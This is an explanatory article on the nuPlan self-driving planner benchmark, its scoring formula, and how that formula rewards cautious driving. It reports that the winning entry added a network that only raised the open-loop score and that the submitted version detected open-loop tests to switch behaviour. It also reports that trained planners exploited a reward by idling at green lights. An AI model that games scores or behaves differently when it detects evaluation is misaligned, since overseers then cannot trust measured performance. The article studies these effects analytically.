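# How closed-loop driving benchmarks can reward conservative behaviour: the nuPlan case

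## What is nuPlan, and what does it ask a planner to do?

nuPlan is a public benchmark for the software that decides where a self-driving car goes. It combines a large body of recorded city driving, a simulator that restarts short stretches of those recordings with new software in control, and rules for scoring what happens next. Motional, a company that develops robotaxis, proposed the benchmark in 2021, released the full dataset in 2022 and ran an international competition on it in 2023. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) still describes it as the primary large-scale benchmark of its kind.

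Most self-driving systems work in stages. Perception software turns camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where those objects will go. The planner uses both to choose the car's path over the next few seconds, and a controller converts the path into steering and acceleration. nuPlan tests only the planner. The car the planner controls is called the ego vehicle.

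Testing planners on real roads is slow, and dangerous if the planner is bad. It also never gives two planners exactly the same traffic situation. An easier alternative is to play back a recording, let the planner propose a path at each moment, and measure how far the proposal lies from what the human driver did. In *nuPlan*, the original proposal for the benchmark, Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) argued that this distance is a poor guide. A driver who has to merge can often do so equally well now or a few seconds later, but the measure penalises whichever option the human did not take. A driver halfway through overtaking should carry on or drop back depending on how the other cars respond, but a recording shows only how they responded to what the human did. They proposed using simulation instead, so that the planner's choices affect what happens next.

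### The recordings

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark makers' full account, describes a finished dataset of 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. People drove all of it manually, with instructions to drive naturally and safely, because a planner trained on another machine's driving might copy that machine's faults. The cities give the dataset variety, with double-parking in Boston, crowded casino drop-off points in Las Vegas and driving on the left in Singapore. The team left out night driving and heavy rain because they would have degraded the labels.

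Those labels matter, since they are what the planner receives in place of camera images. An automatic system went through the recordings afterwards, with future frames available as well as past ones, and marked the position, size and heading of every road user. The simulator treats these labels as the truth. A planner in nuPlan therefore cannot fail because it overlooked a pedestrian, as a real car might. (The labels do contain some errors. The team inferred traffic-light states from the movement of cars at junctions, and reached 68.7% accuracy on a hand-labelled sample.)

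Karnchanachari and colleagues searched the recordings for situations worth testing, using database queries built from simple attributes, such as a vehicle's speed or whether it was in two lanes at once. This gave 73 scenario types, of which the 2023 challenge used 14. They include following a moving vehicle, driving behind a long vehicle, turning left, waiting for a pedestrian, standing still in traffic and starting a lane change. Each label describes what the human driver was doing at the start of the scenario, but the planner does not have to do the same.

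### One step of the simulation

A scenario lasts up to 15 seconds and advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so the planner makes up to 150 decisions. Under the challenge rules that nuPlan (2023) published, the planner gets a map, the current scene, the previous two seconds of the scene, a goal and a route. It has one second of computing time per step. The route is a sequence of road stretches rather than a single lane, so the planner chooses the lane.

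The planner's output is a trajectory: a list of timed positions and headings that reaches at least eight seconds ahead. Nothing forces these positions to be physically possible, and a planner could in principle propose to jump sideways. So the simulator does not simply place the car where the planner wants it. A tracking controller (a linear quadratic regulator, a standard method for following a reference path) works out the steering and acceleration that would best follow the trajectory. A simplified vehicle model with one front and one rear wheel then moves the ego vehicle forward by a tenth of a second. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, write this update as

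$$s^{0}_{t+1} = \mathcal{C}(\pi(m, x)),$$

where $m$ is the map, $x$ the recent positions of all road users, $\pi$ the planner, $\mathcal{C}$ the controller together with its vehicle model, and $s^{0}_{t+1}$ the ego vehicle's next state. The other road users move too, the new positions go into $x$, and the planner starts again. Only the first tenth of a second of each eight-second plan ever takes effect before a new plan replaces it.

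### The same scene in three modes

The challenge had three modes, which determined how the other road users moved and whether the ego vehicle followed the planner's output. Suppose that in the recording a human driver comes up behind a slow delivery truck on a street with two lanes in each direction, moves into the left lane and passes. Another car is following the human driver. The planner under test instead plans to stay in its lane and slow down.

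In **open-loop** evaluation, the ego vehicle repeats the human's drive whatever the planner proposes, so it pulls out and passes the truck. Once per second of recording, the scoring software compares the planner's proposed path with the human's over the next three, five and eight seconds. The proposal to stay behind the truck counts as an error, but the ego vehicle still moves into the left lane, and the planner makes its next proposal from there.

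In **closed-loop** evaluation, the planner controls the ego vehicle. Here it slows and stays behind the truck, so the scene no longer matches the recording. With **non-reactive traffic**, the other vehicles still replay their recorded paths. The car behind had a clear lane in the recording once the human pulled out, so it keeps its speed and hits the ego vehicle from behind. A real driver would have braked, so such crashes are artefacts of the replay, and nuPlan's rules do not hold the ego vehicle responsible for being hit from behind.

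With **reactive traffic**, a simple driver model controls the other vehicles, so the car behind brakes for the ego vehicle instead of hitting it. Motional's *International Teams Advance AV Research in 2023 nuPlan Challenge* (2023) says the main benefit of this mode is that it removes false collisions. The mode is only partly reactive, because pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recorded movements. Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too uncooperative to model.

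Open-loop and closed-loop scores can rank planners in opposite orders. The makers of nuPlan tested, among others, a neural network called UrbanDriver, which they trained to imitate human drivers, and a rule-based planner that follows the middle of its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. On a scale of 0 to 100:

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Closed-loop, reactive |
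|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanDriver (learned) | 90 | 68 | 67 |
| Lane follower (rules) | 30 | 73 | 76 |

Karnchanachari and colleagues attribute the learned planner's drop to unfamiliar situations. Small deviations from human driving add up until the car reaches a situation the training data never covered, where the network has nothing to imitate. A planner that follows fixed rules doesn't have this problem. The challenge ranked entries by the mean of all three scores, so an entrant had to do well at both predicting the human's path and driving.

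### The formula behind the traffic

The driver model in reactive traffic is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. It dates from 2000, when Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets a vehicle's acceleration $\dot{v}$ from its speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead:

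$$\dot{v} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^{2}, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The first two terms describe driving on an empty road. A stationary vehicle accelerates at its maximum rate $a$. Its acceleration falls to zero as its speed $v$ approaches the desired speed $v_0$, and the exponent $\delta$ controls how late this decrease begins. The third term adds braking based on the ratio of the desired gap $s^*$ to the actual gap $s$. Because the ratio is squared, braking increases steeply as the gap closes.

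The desired gap has three parts. The first is a minimum distance $s_0$, which the vehicle keeps even in standing traffic. The second is the distance the vehicle covers in a time $T$, the safety margin that drivers count in seconds. The third depends on $\Delta v$, the speed at which the vehicle is closing on the one ahead, and on $b$, a comfortable braking rate. This third part makes the vehicle start slowing early for a slow or stationary obstacle.

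The lane-following planner in the table above is this formula plus a route search. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* lists its values: $a$ = 1 m/s², $b$ = 3 m/s², $s_0$ = 1 m, $T$ = 1.5 s, $\delta$ = 4, and the speed limit as $v_0$. In the delivery truck example, the limit is 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the truck is driving at 10 m/s. When the ego vehicle is 45 metres from the truck and still travelling at the limit, the desired gap is also about 45 metres, and the planner brakes at roughly 1 m/s². The ego vehicle slows to the truck's speed and stays just under 18 metres behind it. The equation has no term for the adjacent lane because Treiber and colleagues deliberately confined themselves to phenomena for which lane changes are unimportant.

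On city streets, the simulator has to identify which object is "ahead" before it can apply the formula. It searches the map for a path along lane centerlines, widens that path to the width of the vehicle, and takes the nearest object that overlaps it as the leader. For merging traffic, it can also stretch the outlines of other vehicles in proportion to their speed, so that a vehicle about to cut in counts as a leader a little sooner. The simulated driver still responds only to what is in front, and Peng and colleagues criticise the reactive traffic for this.

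IDM controls the simulated traffic in nuPlan and also serves as a baseline planner. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner behind the winning 2023 entry, uses IDM to generate candidate paths.

### Val14 and the puzzle

The challenge's test scenarios were secret, so researchers needed a public set to compare planners on. Dauner and colleagues, who had won the challenge, built one called Val14 from nuPlan's validation recordings. They took at most 100 scenarios of each of the 14 challenge types, with starting points at least 15 seconds apart. Some types had fewer than 100, so the total was 1,118. Results on Val14 agreed well with the challenge leaderboard, and it became the usual benchmark for comparing planners.

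The official test server is no longer available, according to *Sequence of Expert* (2025), and researchers often use Val14 both to choose the best version of their planner and to report its final result. Some high published scores may therefore reflect selection on the same scenarios used for scoring. Papers usually give two closed-loop scores (CLS) from 0 to 100, CLS-NR with non-reactive traffic and CLS-R with reactive traffic. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists PDM-Closed at 92.8 for CLS-NR and 92.1 for CLS-R.

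*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of autonomous driving as carrying people safely, comfortably and efficiently while obeying traffic rules and dealing safely with other road users. This aim cannot be measured directly in simulation, so the closed-loop score combines things a computer can check, such as collisions, distance covered and speeding. It is therefore a proxy score, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal, which here is good driving.

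Conservative behaviour here means avoiding penalties by forgoing manoeuvres, for example by staying in lane behind a slow vehicle. This is often reasonable, and a careful human might do the same. But over 15 seconds, a planner that can pass but waits because waiting is safer can look identical to one that cannot pass at all. Karnchanachari and colleagues concede that their "metrics reward conservative driving", and that a planner which merely avoids collisions and stays on the road may outscore one that tries to drive like a person. The 2021 proposal included separate measures for lane changes, such as the time gap to vehicles in the lane the car is entering, but the 2023 challenge did not use them.

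Fifty teams responded to that challenge, and the winning planner could not change lanes. Lane changes are common enough in city driving to be one of the 14 scenario types, but being unable to make them did not lower the planner's score enough to keep it from winning.

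## How does nuPlan's score trade caution against progress?

After each closed-loop scenario, nuPlan's software computes eight sub-scores from the path the ego vehicle drove, each between 0 and 1. Four of them are gates, which multiply everything else, so a zero on any gate makes the whole scenario worth zero. The other four go into a weighted mean. Karnchanachari and colleagues print the formula without dividing by the sum of the weights, which is 16. Dauner and colleagues include the division, and with the weights filled in their version reads

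$$\text{score} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot MP \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 4\,SC + 2\,C}{16}.$$

A planner's closed-loop score is the plain average over all scenarios, times 100. nuPlan's documentation gives the thresholds:

| Sub-score | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | gate | 1 with none; 0.5 after one with an object such as a traffic cone; 0 after one with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or after several with objects |
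| Drivable area (DAC) | gate | 0 if any corner of the car is ever more than 0.3 m outside the drivable area; otherwise 1 |
| Driving direction (DDC) | gate | 1 if the car never moves more than 2 m against the traffic flow within one second; 0.5 for 2 to 6 m; 0 beyond 6 m |
| Making progress (MP) | gate | 0 if the car covers less than 20% of the human's distance; otherwise 1 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | weight 5 | 1 if it stays above 0.95 s throughout; otherwise 0 |
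| Ego progress (EP) | weight 5 | distance along the route divided by the human's, capped at 1 |
| Speed-limit compliance (SC) | weight 4 | 1 without speeding, falling to 0 at an average excess of 2.23 m/s (5 mph) |
| Comfort (C) | weight 2 | 1 if acceleration, turning and jerk all stay within limits; otherwise 0 |

(One table in the documentation lists driving direction with a weight of 5. The text beside it treats driving direction as a gate, and so do both papers.)

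nuPlan calculates time to collision by projecting the ego vehicle and other road users forward at their present speed and heading, in steps of 0.1 seconds for up to three seconds, and recording when their outlines first overlap. The shortest time to collision in the scenario determines the result. The comfort limits come from human driving. They allow braking of up to 4.05 m/s², acceleration of up to 2.40 m/s² and sideways acceleration of up to 4.89 m/s². The vehicle may turn at up to 0.95 rad/s, and that rate may change by up to 1.93 rad/s². Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, may reach 4.13 m/s³ along the direction of travel and 8.37 m/s³ overall. A single breach of any of these limits reduces the comfort score to zero.

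Six of the eight sub-scores change in steps, and only progress and speed compliance change smoothly. A planner that makes slightly less progress therefore loses only a little of its score, while even a slight near miss lowers the relevant sub-score by a full step.

### The price of driving slowly

Take a drive without a single fault that covers a fraction $r$ of the human's distance. Time to collision, speed compliance and comfort contribute 11 of the 16 parts whatever $r$ is, so as long as $r$ is at least 0.2 the drive scores

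$$\frac{11 + 5r}{16}.$$

Each percentage point of lost progress therefore lowers the score by slightly less than a third of a point out of 100. In the delivery truck example, a human who passes the truck and drives at the 15 m/s limit covers 225 metres in 15 seconds. A lane follower that starts 45 metres behind the truck and slows according to the IDM formula covers about 176 metres, or 78% as much. It scores 93, so never overtaking lowers its score by seven points.

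An otherwise faultless drive scores 84 if it covers half the human's distance and 75 if it covers one fifth. Just below one fifth, the gate sets the score to zero. Without that gate, a car that never moved would score 69 in every scenario where it committed no other fault. A stationary car can earn full marks if the human also stayed still for the whole scenario, for example in a queue, because the software counts any distance under 10 centimetres as 10 centimetres for both the human and the planner.

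A TTC breach lowers the score by 31 points, the most that the progress term can add. A planner that matches the human's distance but lets TTC fall below 0.95 seconds once therefore scores 69, while one that covers only a fifth of that distance without a breach scores 75. Human drivers also breach the limit. When Dauner and colleagues replayed the human drives of Val14, 6% of them did so, which is one reason replayed human driving scores only 93.5 with non-reactive traffic (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025, *CaRL*).

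A planner also loses more points by speeding than it gains in progress. If the limit is 15 m/s and the human drove at 16, a planner that keeps to the limit loses two points for progress, while one that matches the human loses eleven for speeding. Few people would object to favouring the speed limit, but it means a planner cannot get full marks wherever the human broke the limit, which Dauner and colleagues say happened frequently.

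A general weakness of the score is that most of its points reward the absence of faults, and a slow car has fewer chances to commit any. Jaeger and colleagues saw an extreme case of this when they trained planners with a reward taken from an earlier planner. That reward added up separate terms for speed, position and heading, and it counted standing still at a red light as driving at the ideal speed. Some of the planners learned to stay put when the light turned green, since the next red would soon bring more reward. Many training runs eventually got past this, but the finished planners still approached green lights more slowly than usual. In Jaeger and colleagues' own reward, distance covered is the main term and is multiplied down for infractions, so a car that covers a fifth of the route gets at most about a fifth of the reward. nuPlan's gates are also multipliers, but they apply to a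 sum in which distance has a share of only five sixteenths.

### When does a lane change pay?

Suppose now that the planner could change lanes and thereby match the human's distance, but that doing so carries a probability $p$ of an at-fault collision with another vehicle. A successful lane change scores 1 and a crash scores 0, so the expected score is $1 - p$. Staying in lane scores $(11 + 5r)/16$ for certain. Changing lanes is the better choice only if

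$$p < \frac{5(1 - r)}{16}.$$

| Share of human's distance if the car stays in lane | Score for staying | Highest crash risk worth taking | Highest risk of a TTC breach worth taking, if there is no crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.4 | 1.6% | 5% |
| 90% | 96.9 | 3.1% | 10% |
| 78% (delivery truck) | 93.1 | 6.9% | 22% |
| 60% | 87.5 | 12.5% | 40% |
| 20% | 75.0 | 25% | 80% |

The last column matters because a lane change can lose points without causing a crash. A TTC breach takes away 31 points and an uncomfortable swerve 12.5. If $q$ and $c$ are their respective probabilities, the condition becomes roughly $16p + 5q + 2c < 5(1 - r)$. For a planner that loses 10% of the distance by waiting, the right-hand side is 0.5. If one lane change in a hundred causes a crash and one in ten breaches the TTC limit, the left-hand side is at least 0.66, so the planner's expected score is higher if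 it stays in its lane. A lane change that is certain to breach the TTC limit never raises the score, since even the slowest car that passes the progress gate can regain only 25 points.

All of this assumes that the human made the faster choice. If the human sat behind the truck for 15 seconds, a planner that also sits there has $r = 1$, and the break-even risk is zero. Overtaking then cannot gain points and may lose them, however well the planner does it, because nuPlan caps progress at the human's distance. This is perhaps the least visible of the score's biases, and several of the 14 challenge types select moments when the human was waiting or following.

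The driving-direction gate matters when a planner can only get past an obstacle, such as a double-parked van, by using the oncoming lane. Driving there at more than 2 m/s (7 km/h) halves the scenario's score, and driving at more than 6 m/s (22 km/h) reduces it to zero. A planner that has already covered a fifth of the human's distance when it reaches the van scores at least 75 points by waiting behind it. If it drives around the van at 15 km/h, as many people would, it scores at most 50.

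### Which collisions count

nuPlan sorts collisions into five kinds and blames the ego vehicle for some of them. Hitting something stationary is always the ego vehicle's fault, and so is hitting a moving road user with the front bumper. Being hit from behind is not, and neither is any collision that happens while the ego vehicle stands still. A side collision depends on where the ego vehicle was. If it was fully inside one lane, nuPlan does not blame it. If it straddled two lanes, as every car must during a lane change, nuPlan does. Dauner and colleagues add that side collisions in intersections count as well.

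These rules avoid penalising the planner for many of the false collisions that replayed traffic causes. But they assign fault by position, which favours an ego vehicle that stays in the middle of its lane. If a replayed car drifts into an ego vehicle that is keeping its lane, the collision doesn't lower the score. If the ego vehicle is changing lanes and they collide because the replayed car doesn't make room, the scenario scores zero, even where a real driver would have slowed down to let it in.

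The TTC rule likewise excludes vehicles behind the ego vehicle. It always covers road users ahead and crossing traffic, but it covers vehicles alongside only while the ego vehicle is between lanes or in an intersection. A planner can therefore brake sharply in front of a following car without losing points for collisions or TTC, provided that it stays within the comfort limit of 4.05 m/s². If the following car hits it, nuPlan excludes that car from scoring for the rest of the scenario.

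nuPlan's score does not penalise lane changes as such. Some rewards used to train driving software do, and Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object to them in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* because a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian or an erratic driver. They follow the textbook advice to measure outcomes and leave open how to achieve them. nuPlan mostly follows that advice too, but it is biased against lane changes because a car between lanes can incur two penalties that a car in its lane cannot.

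### Too lenient and too timid

In nuPlan's score, making progress 10% faster offsets a 3% chance of a crash. No reasonable driver would accept that trade. The same calculation that discourages lane changes is therefore far too lenient about collisions.

Knox and colleagues devised a way to measure this kind of leniency. They examined rewards from published work on reinforcement learning, in which software learns to drive by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. For nine of these rewards, they could compare three outcomes: the car reaches its destination, crashes halfway, or stays parked. Seven of the nine gave a higher score for crashing than for staying parked. For the other two, the team calculated the crash risk at which driving and staying parked score the same. The stricter of the two gives −31 for arriving, −120 for staying parked and −516 for crashing. Its break-even crash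 risk is 3.8% on a 40-metre trip, or about one collision per kilometre.

Knox and colleagues compared this with an estimated crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which they calculated by multiplying the police-reported rate for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drivers would be acceptable.

Their analysis concerns rewards used for training, but they intend the test for performance metrics too. In any nuPlan scenario where the human drove on, a planner that stays parked fails the progress gate and scores zero, the same as a planner that crashes. Any drive with even a slight chance of success therefore has a higher expected score than staying parked. This is only slightly better than the seven rewards that ranked crashing above staying parked.

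The 3.1% break-even risk converts into distance in the same way. If every 15-second scenario covered 225 metres and contained one such lane change, the planner would have a collision about every seven kilometres. On the figures of Knox and colleagues, the drunk teenager has one about every 2,000 kilometres. The comparison is rough, since nuPlan counts every overlap of two outlines as a collision and the police never hear of most scrapes, but a factor of nearly 300 leaves a wide margin for error. The severity of a crash doesn't affect the score either. nuPlan's software estimates it, but only for display.

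A score that tolerates so many crashes can still reward timidity, partly because the planners were not very good. In the non-reactive part of the 2023 challenge, the entries ranked second to fourth overall lost between 4 and 7 points out of 100 on the collision sub-score, according to Karnchanachari and colleagues. Those figures cover all their driving, not lane changes specifically, and replayed traffic may have caused some of the collisions. Still, they suggest that an extra risk of 3% was realistic for such planners. Staying in lane is the right decision for a planner like that, both in the benchmark and on a real road.

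The collision term would be negligible for a planner that changed lanes as safely as a competent human, but the reward for changing lanes would be small. The planner could gain 3 points where waiting loses a tenth of the distance, 7 in the truck example, and none where the human also waited. It would risk losing 31 points by breaching a TTC limit that humans sometimes breach.

Changing the weights would not fix both faults. Raising the weight of progress from 5 to 10 makes the lane change more attractive, but it also raises the acceptable crash risk at $r = 0.9$ from 3.1% to 4.8%. Penalising a crash by more than the loss of a scenario's score would bring the acceptable risk closer to what people tolerate on roads, but it would make waiting an even better choice for a mediocre planner. Knox and colleagues discuss a similar objection in training, where a heavy collision penalty can teach an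 inexperienced planner never to move off. They suggest starting with a planner that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually as the planner improves. A benchmark cannot adjust its penalty this way because it has to apply the same one to good and bad planners.

### The makers' explanation

Karnchanachari and colleagues base their admission that the metrics reward conservative driving on a breakdown of scores by scenario type. It compares, among others, the lane follower and UrbanDriver, the network trained to imitate humans. Some of the results, with non-reactive and reactive traffic:

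| Scenario type | Lane follower | UrbanDriver |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a long vehicle | 99 / 100 | 99 / 98 |
| Stationary in traffic | 97 / 97 | 94 / 93 |
| Stopping behind another vehicle | 95 / 95 | 91 / 84 |
| Changing lane | 61 / 59 | 81 / 74 |
| All 14 types | 73 / 76 | 68 / 67 |

The first three rows fit the admission well. Where the human followed or waited, a planner that can only follow and wait gets a nearly full score. The lane-change row fits less well. The imitator leads there by 20 points with non-reactive traffic and by 15 with reactive traffic, so the score can evidently separate the two planners in such scenes. Lost progress alone can't explain the lane follower's average of 61, since an otherwise faultless drive that passes the progress gate earns at least 75. The lane follower must also have failed a gate or breached the TTC limit in a fair number of these scenarios. Being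 unable to change lanes therefore sometimes lowers the score a great deal, but each of those scenarios counts no more in the overall average than each of the many where changing lanes wouldn't help.

Karnchanachari and colleagues call the formula "an initial proposal" that reflects the natural importance of each metric, and say that they tuned it by hand for their dataset and simulator. They chose the thresholds with legal requirements and natural human driving in mind. There is no comparable yardstick for the weights, and they don't explain why a TTC breach should lower the score by exactly as much as losing all credit for progress. Hand-tuning is normal in this field. All eight research groups that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their weights by trial and error until the driving looked satisfactory. Knox and colleagues warn that weights found this way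 may fit the situation they were tuned in and have unknown effects elsewhere.

As a remedy, nuPlan's makers propose finer-grained metrics that depend on the scenario, so that a benchmark could distinguish driving that merely obeys the rules from driving people would want. The 2023 formula applies the same eight sub-scores and weights to a car standing in a queue and to a car that needs to change lanes.

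## How did a planner that never changes lanes win the nuPlan challenge?

The winning entry, CS_Tu, came from a team at the University of Tübingen and Bosch. It combined a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed (PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model), which did all the driving, with a neural network that affected only the open-loop score. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes PDM-Closed as the IDM lane follower extended with ideas from model predictive control, a standard engineering method in which a controller simulates several possible actions with an internal model, carries out the start of the best one and then repeats the calculation. PDM-Closed takes about 91 milliseconds per round, well within the challenge's one-second limit.

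### One planning cycle

PDM-Closed first searches nuPlan's map for the shortest chain of lanes along the given route and joins the middles of those lanes into a centerline to follow. The plain IDM planner does much the same, but it measures length in lanes instead of metres, so it sometimes takes a detour. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAD-LAD* that PDM-Closed fixes its paths at the start of a scenario and never updates them, even if an obstacle blocks the way.

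The planner then forecasts traffic by assuming every road user will keep its current speed and heading for eight seconds. To save computing time, it considers only the nearest 50 vehicles, 25 pedestrians, 10 bicycles and 50 stationary objects. A red light on the route counts as a stationary object.

PDM-Closed next generates 15 proposals, each four seconds long. When the team calibrated the IDM formula, no single target speed worked everywhere, because some made the car aggressive and others made it too slow. PDM-Closed therefore runs the formula with five target speeds, at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the speed limit, and combines each with three lateral positions (on the centerline and one metre to either side of it). It also raises the formula's maximum acceleration from the plain planner's 1 m/s² to 1.5 and the exponent from 4 to 10, so the car keeps accelerating hard until it is close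 to its target speed.

nuPlan's tracking controller follows trajectories imperfectly, so the car's actual path can differ from the proposal. PDM-Closed therefore runs each proposal through its own copy of nuPlan's controller and vehicle model. The copy is faster than the original but produces the same output.

The planner scores the 15 simulated drives against its traffic forecast, using a near copy of nuPlan's closed-loop score. Written in the same notation as the official formula, the internal score is

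$$NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP^{*} + 2\,C}{12}.$$

The team left out two of the eight official sub-scores. It omitted speed-limit compliance because the IDM proposals' target speeds never exceed the limit, and the progress gate because it depends on how far the human drove, which is unavailable to a planner during the test. For the same reason, $EP^{*}$ replaces the official progress measure with a proposal's progress divided by that of the proposal that gets farthest without failing a gate.

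PDM-Closed outputs the proposal with the highest score, extended to eight seconds. If even this proposal leads to an at-fault collision within two seconds, the planner brakes as hard as it can instead.

In the delivery truck example, the five target speeds are 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 m/s. The car drops back at the three lowest, which are below the truck's 10 m/s, and follows the truck at the two highest. It follows most closely at 15 m/s, so that proposal wins. The car settles about 16 metres behind the truck, compared with 18 for the plain IDM planner. No proposal overtakes, since all of them stay within a metre of the centerline and the middle of the next lane is more than three metres away. The winning proposal also gets full marks for progress in the internal score, because none of the other 14 gets farther. By the official measure, the car covers only about 80% of the human's distance, but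 the internal score doesn't include that comparison.

### The result

On Val14, PDM-Closed scored far above both the plain IDM planner and the learned planners that the team tested:

| Planner | CLS-NR | CLS-R | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanDriver (learned) | 53 | 50 | 82 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 73 | 72 | 64 |
| IDM lane follower | 76 | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 92 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed plus a network) | 93 | 92 | 84 |
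| Replayed human drive | 94 | 80 | 100 |

(The team trained its own version of UrbanDriver, which did worse than the version that nuPlan's makers tested.)

The entry scored 93 in both closed-loop modes and 83 in the open-loop mode, for an average of 90. The runner-up averaged 87. Dauner and colleagues count 25 participating teams, Motional counts 50, and OpenDriveLab (2023), which hosted the challenge page, counts 52. None of them explains the difference. Perhaps many teams signed up without getting a valid entry onto the final leaderboard.

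In the sub-scores that Karnchanachari and colleagues published for non-reactive traffic, the winner made about the same progress as the runner-up (91.4 against 91.5) and was less comfortable (92 against 99). It gained its lead by committing fewer infractions. It did better on at-fault collisions (98.8 against 96.3), speeding (99.7 against 96.0) and every other sub-score.

At least one of the leading rivals could change lanes. The fourth-placed planner, GameFormer, followed a centerline that included lane changes when certain hand-written criteria were met, according to *Vehicle Motion Planning using Data-Driven Simulation* (Dauner, 2023), the master's thesis of the team member who programmed PDM-Closed. GameFormer's progress score with non-reactive traffic was 84, seven points below the winner's. Being able to change lanes was therefore not enough to make more progress than the winner, but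 the two planners differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't show that lane changes slowed GameFormer down.

PDM-Closed has since lost its lead over learned planners. Jaeger and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network that scored 93.9 with non-reactive traffic and 93.1 with reactive traffic. It was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both settings.

### What the neural network was for

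PDM-Closed alone would probably not have won. On Val14 it scores only 42 in open-loop evaluation, because its eight-second plans differ greatly from what the human driver did. That lowers the average of its three scores to 76, about the same as the UrbanDriver baseline's 75 on the leaderboard and well below the fourth-placed team's 83.

The team got around this with an observation about the simulator. In closed-loop mode, nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a planned trajectory. The open-loop score depends mostly on the positions after that. A planner can therefore drive by one plan and be graded in open-loop mode largely on another. PDM-Hybrid, the published version, does this by adding a learned correction to the later part of the plan:

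$$w^{t}_{\text{Hybrid}} = w^{t}_{\text{Closed}} + \mathbb{1}_{[t>C]}\;\phi^{t}(w_{\text{Closed}}, c, h).$$

Here $w^{t}$ is the planned position at time $t$, and $\phi$ is a small neural network that takes PDM-Closed's plan, the centerline $c$ and the car's recent motion $h$ as inputs. The bracketed term is 1 after the cut-off time $C$ and 0 before it. With $C$ at two seconds, the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84 while both closed-loop scores stay the same. Dauner and colleagues say that the hybrid executes "identical driving maneuvers". If the network can correct the whole plan ($C = 0$), the open-loop score rises to 87 but the reactive closed-loop score falls from 92 to 58.

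The version submitted to the challenge used a larger network and a method for detecting whether a test was open-loop or closed-loop. *Predictive Driver Model*, the technical report on the entry by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, explains that the planner simulated its previous plan one step ahead and compared the result with the car's actual position. If the two differed noticeably, the car was not following the plan, so the test had to be open-loop and the planner could skip the rule-based part. The report presents this as a way to save computing time. Dauner's thesis adds that it also protected the open-loop score, since the network could then supply the whole plan. He calls the method "arguably less elegant" and says it has no real-world application. The team removed it from the published version.

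Motional and Karnchanachari et al. concluded from the challenge that combining rules with learning was the most effective approach. The winning entry is weak evidence that such hybrids drive better, because its learned part did none of the driving. The runners-up are better evidence because their networks proposed the paths, which rule-based steps then corrected.

### Which parts earned the points

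To find out why PDM-Closed did so much better than plain IDM, Dauner removed one part at a time and reran Val14. The lower half of the table covers the internal score the planner uses to choose among its proposals.

| Part removed | CLS-NR | CLS-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 92 |
| Simulation of the controller | 80 | 80 |
| Traffic forecast | 86 | 86 |
| Choice of target speeds | 88 | 88 |
| Lateral offsets | 89 | 89 |
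| Emergency brake | 91 | 91 |
| Progress, from the internal score | 77 | 77 |
| Drivable area, from the internal score | 82 | 81 |
| Time to collision, from the internal score | 91 | 90 |
| At-fault collisions, from the internal score | 91 | 91 |
| Driving direction, from the internal score | 92 | 92 |
| Comfort, from the internal score | 93 | 92 |

The controller simulation is the planner's most important component. Without it, the predicted positions of the car are inaccurate, because the car does not follow each proposal exactly, and PDM-Closed's TTC sub-score in reactive traffic drops from 94 to 77. The simple traffic forecast adds six or seven points and takes almost no extra computing time.

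Progress is the most important term in the internal score. Most proposals pass the gates and keep the time to collision above the limit, so progress usually decides between them. Without the progress term, PDM-Closed covers on average only 59% of the human's distance in reactive traffic, yet it still scores 77, the same as the plain IDM planner. With the term, it picks the fastest of its safe proposals, so its caution comes from the set of proposals it chooses from.

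### Where it still loses points

Dauner and colleagues also published sub-scores for PDM-Hybrid on Val14, along with those of the human drivers, whose recorded paths the simulator replayed in non-reactive traffic:

| Sub-score | PDM-Hybrid, non-reactive | PDM-Hybrid, reactive | Human replay, non-reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Drivable area | 100 | 99 | 98 |
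| Driving direction | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Making progress | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Time to collision | 93 | 93 | 94 |
| Ego progress | 92 | 90 | 99 |
| Speed-limit compliance | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Comfort | 95 | 95 | 99 |

About 2% of scenarios still end in an at-fault collision. Some of these collisions may be unavoidable, because the simulation contains only what the human's car could detect at the time. If the ego vehicle gets ahead of where the human's car was, an object can appear right in front of it.

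The team says the planner's main weakness is progress, and attributes this to the conflict between keeping up with human drivers and obeying the speed limit. With the official weights, a progress score of 90 to 92 lowers the total by about three points. Some of this loss is surely due to slower vehicles that the planner cannot pass, but the published figures don't separate the two causes.

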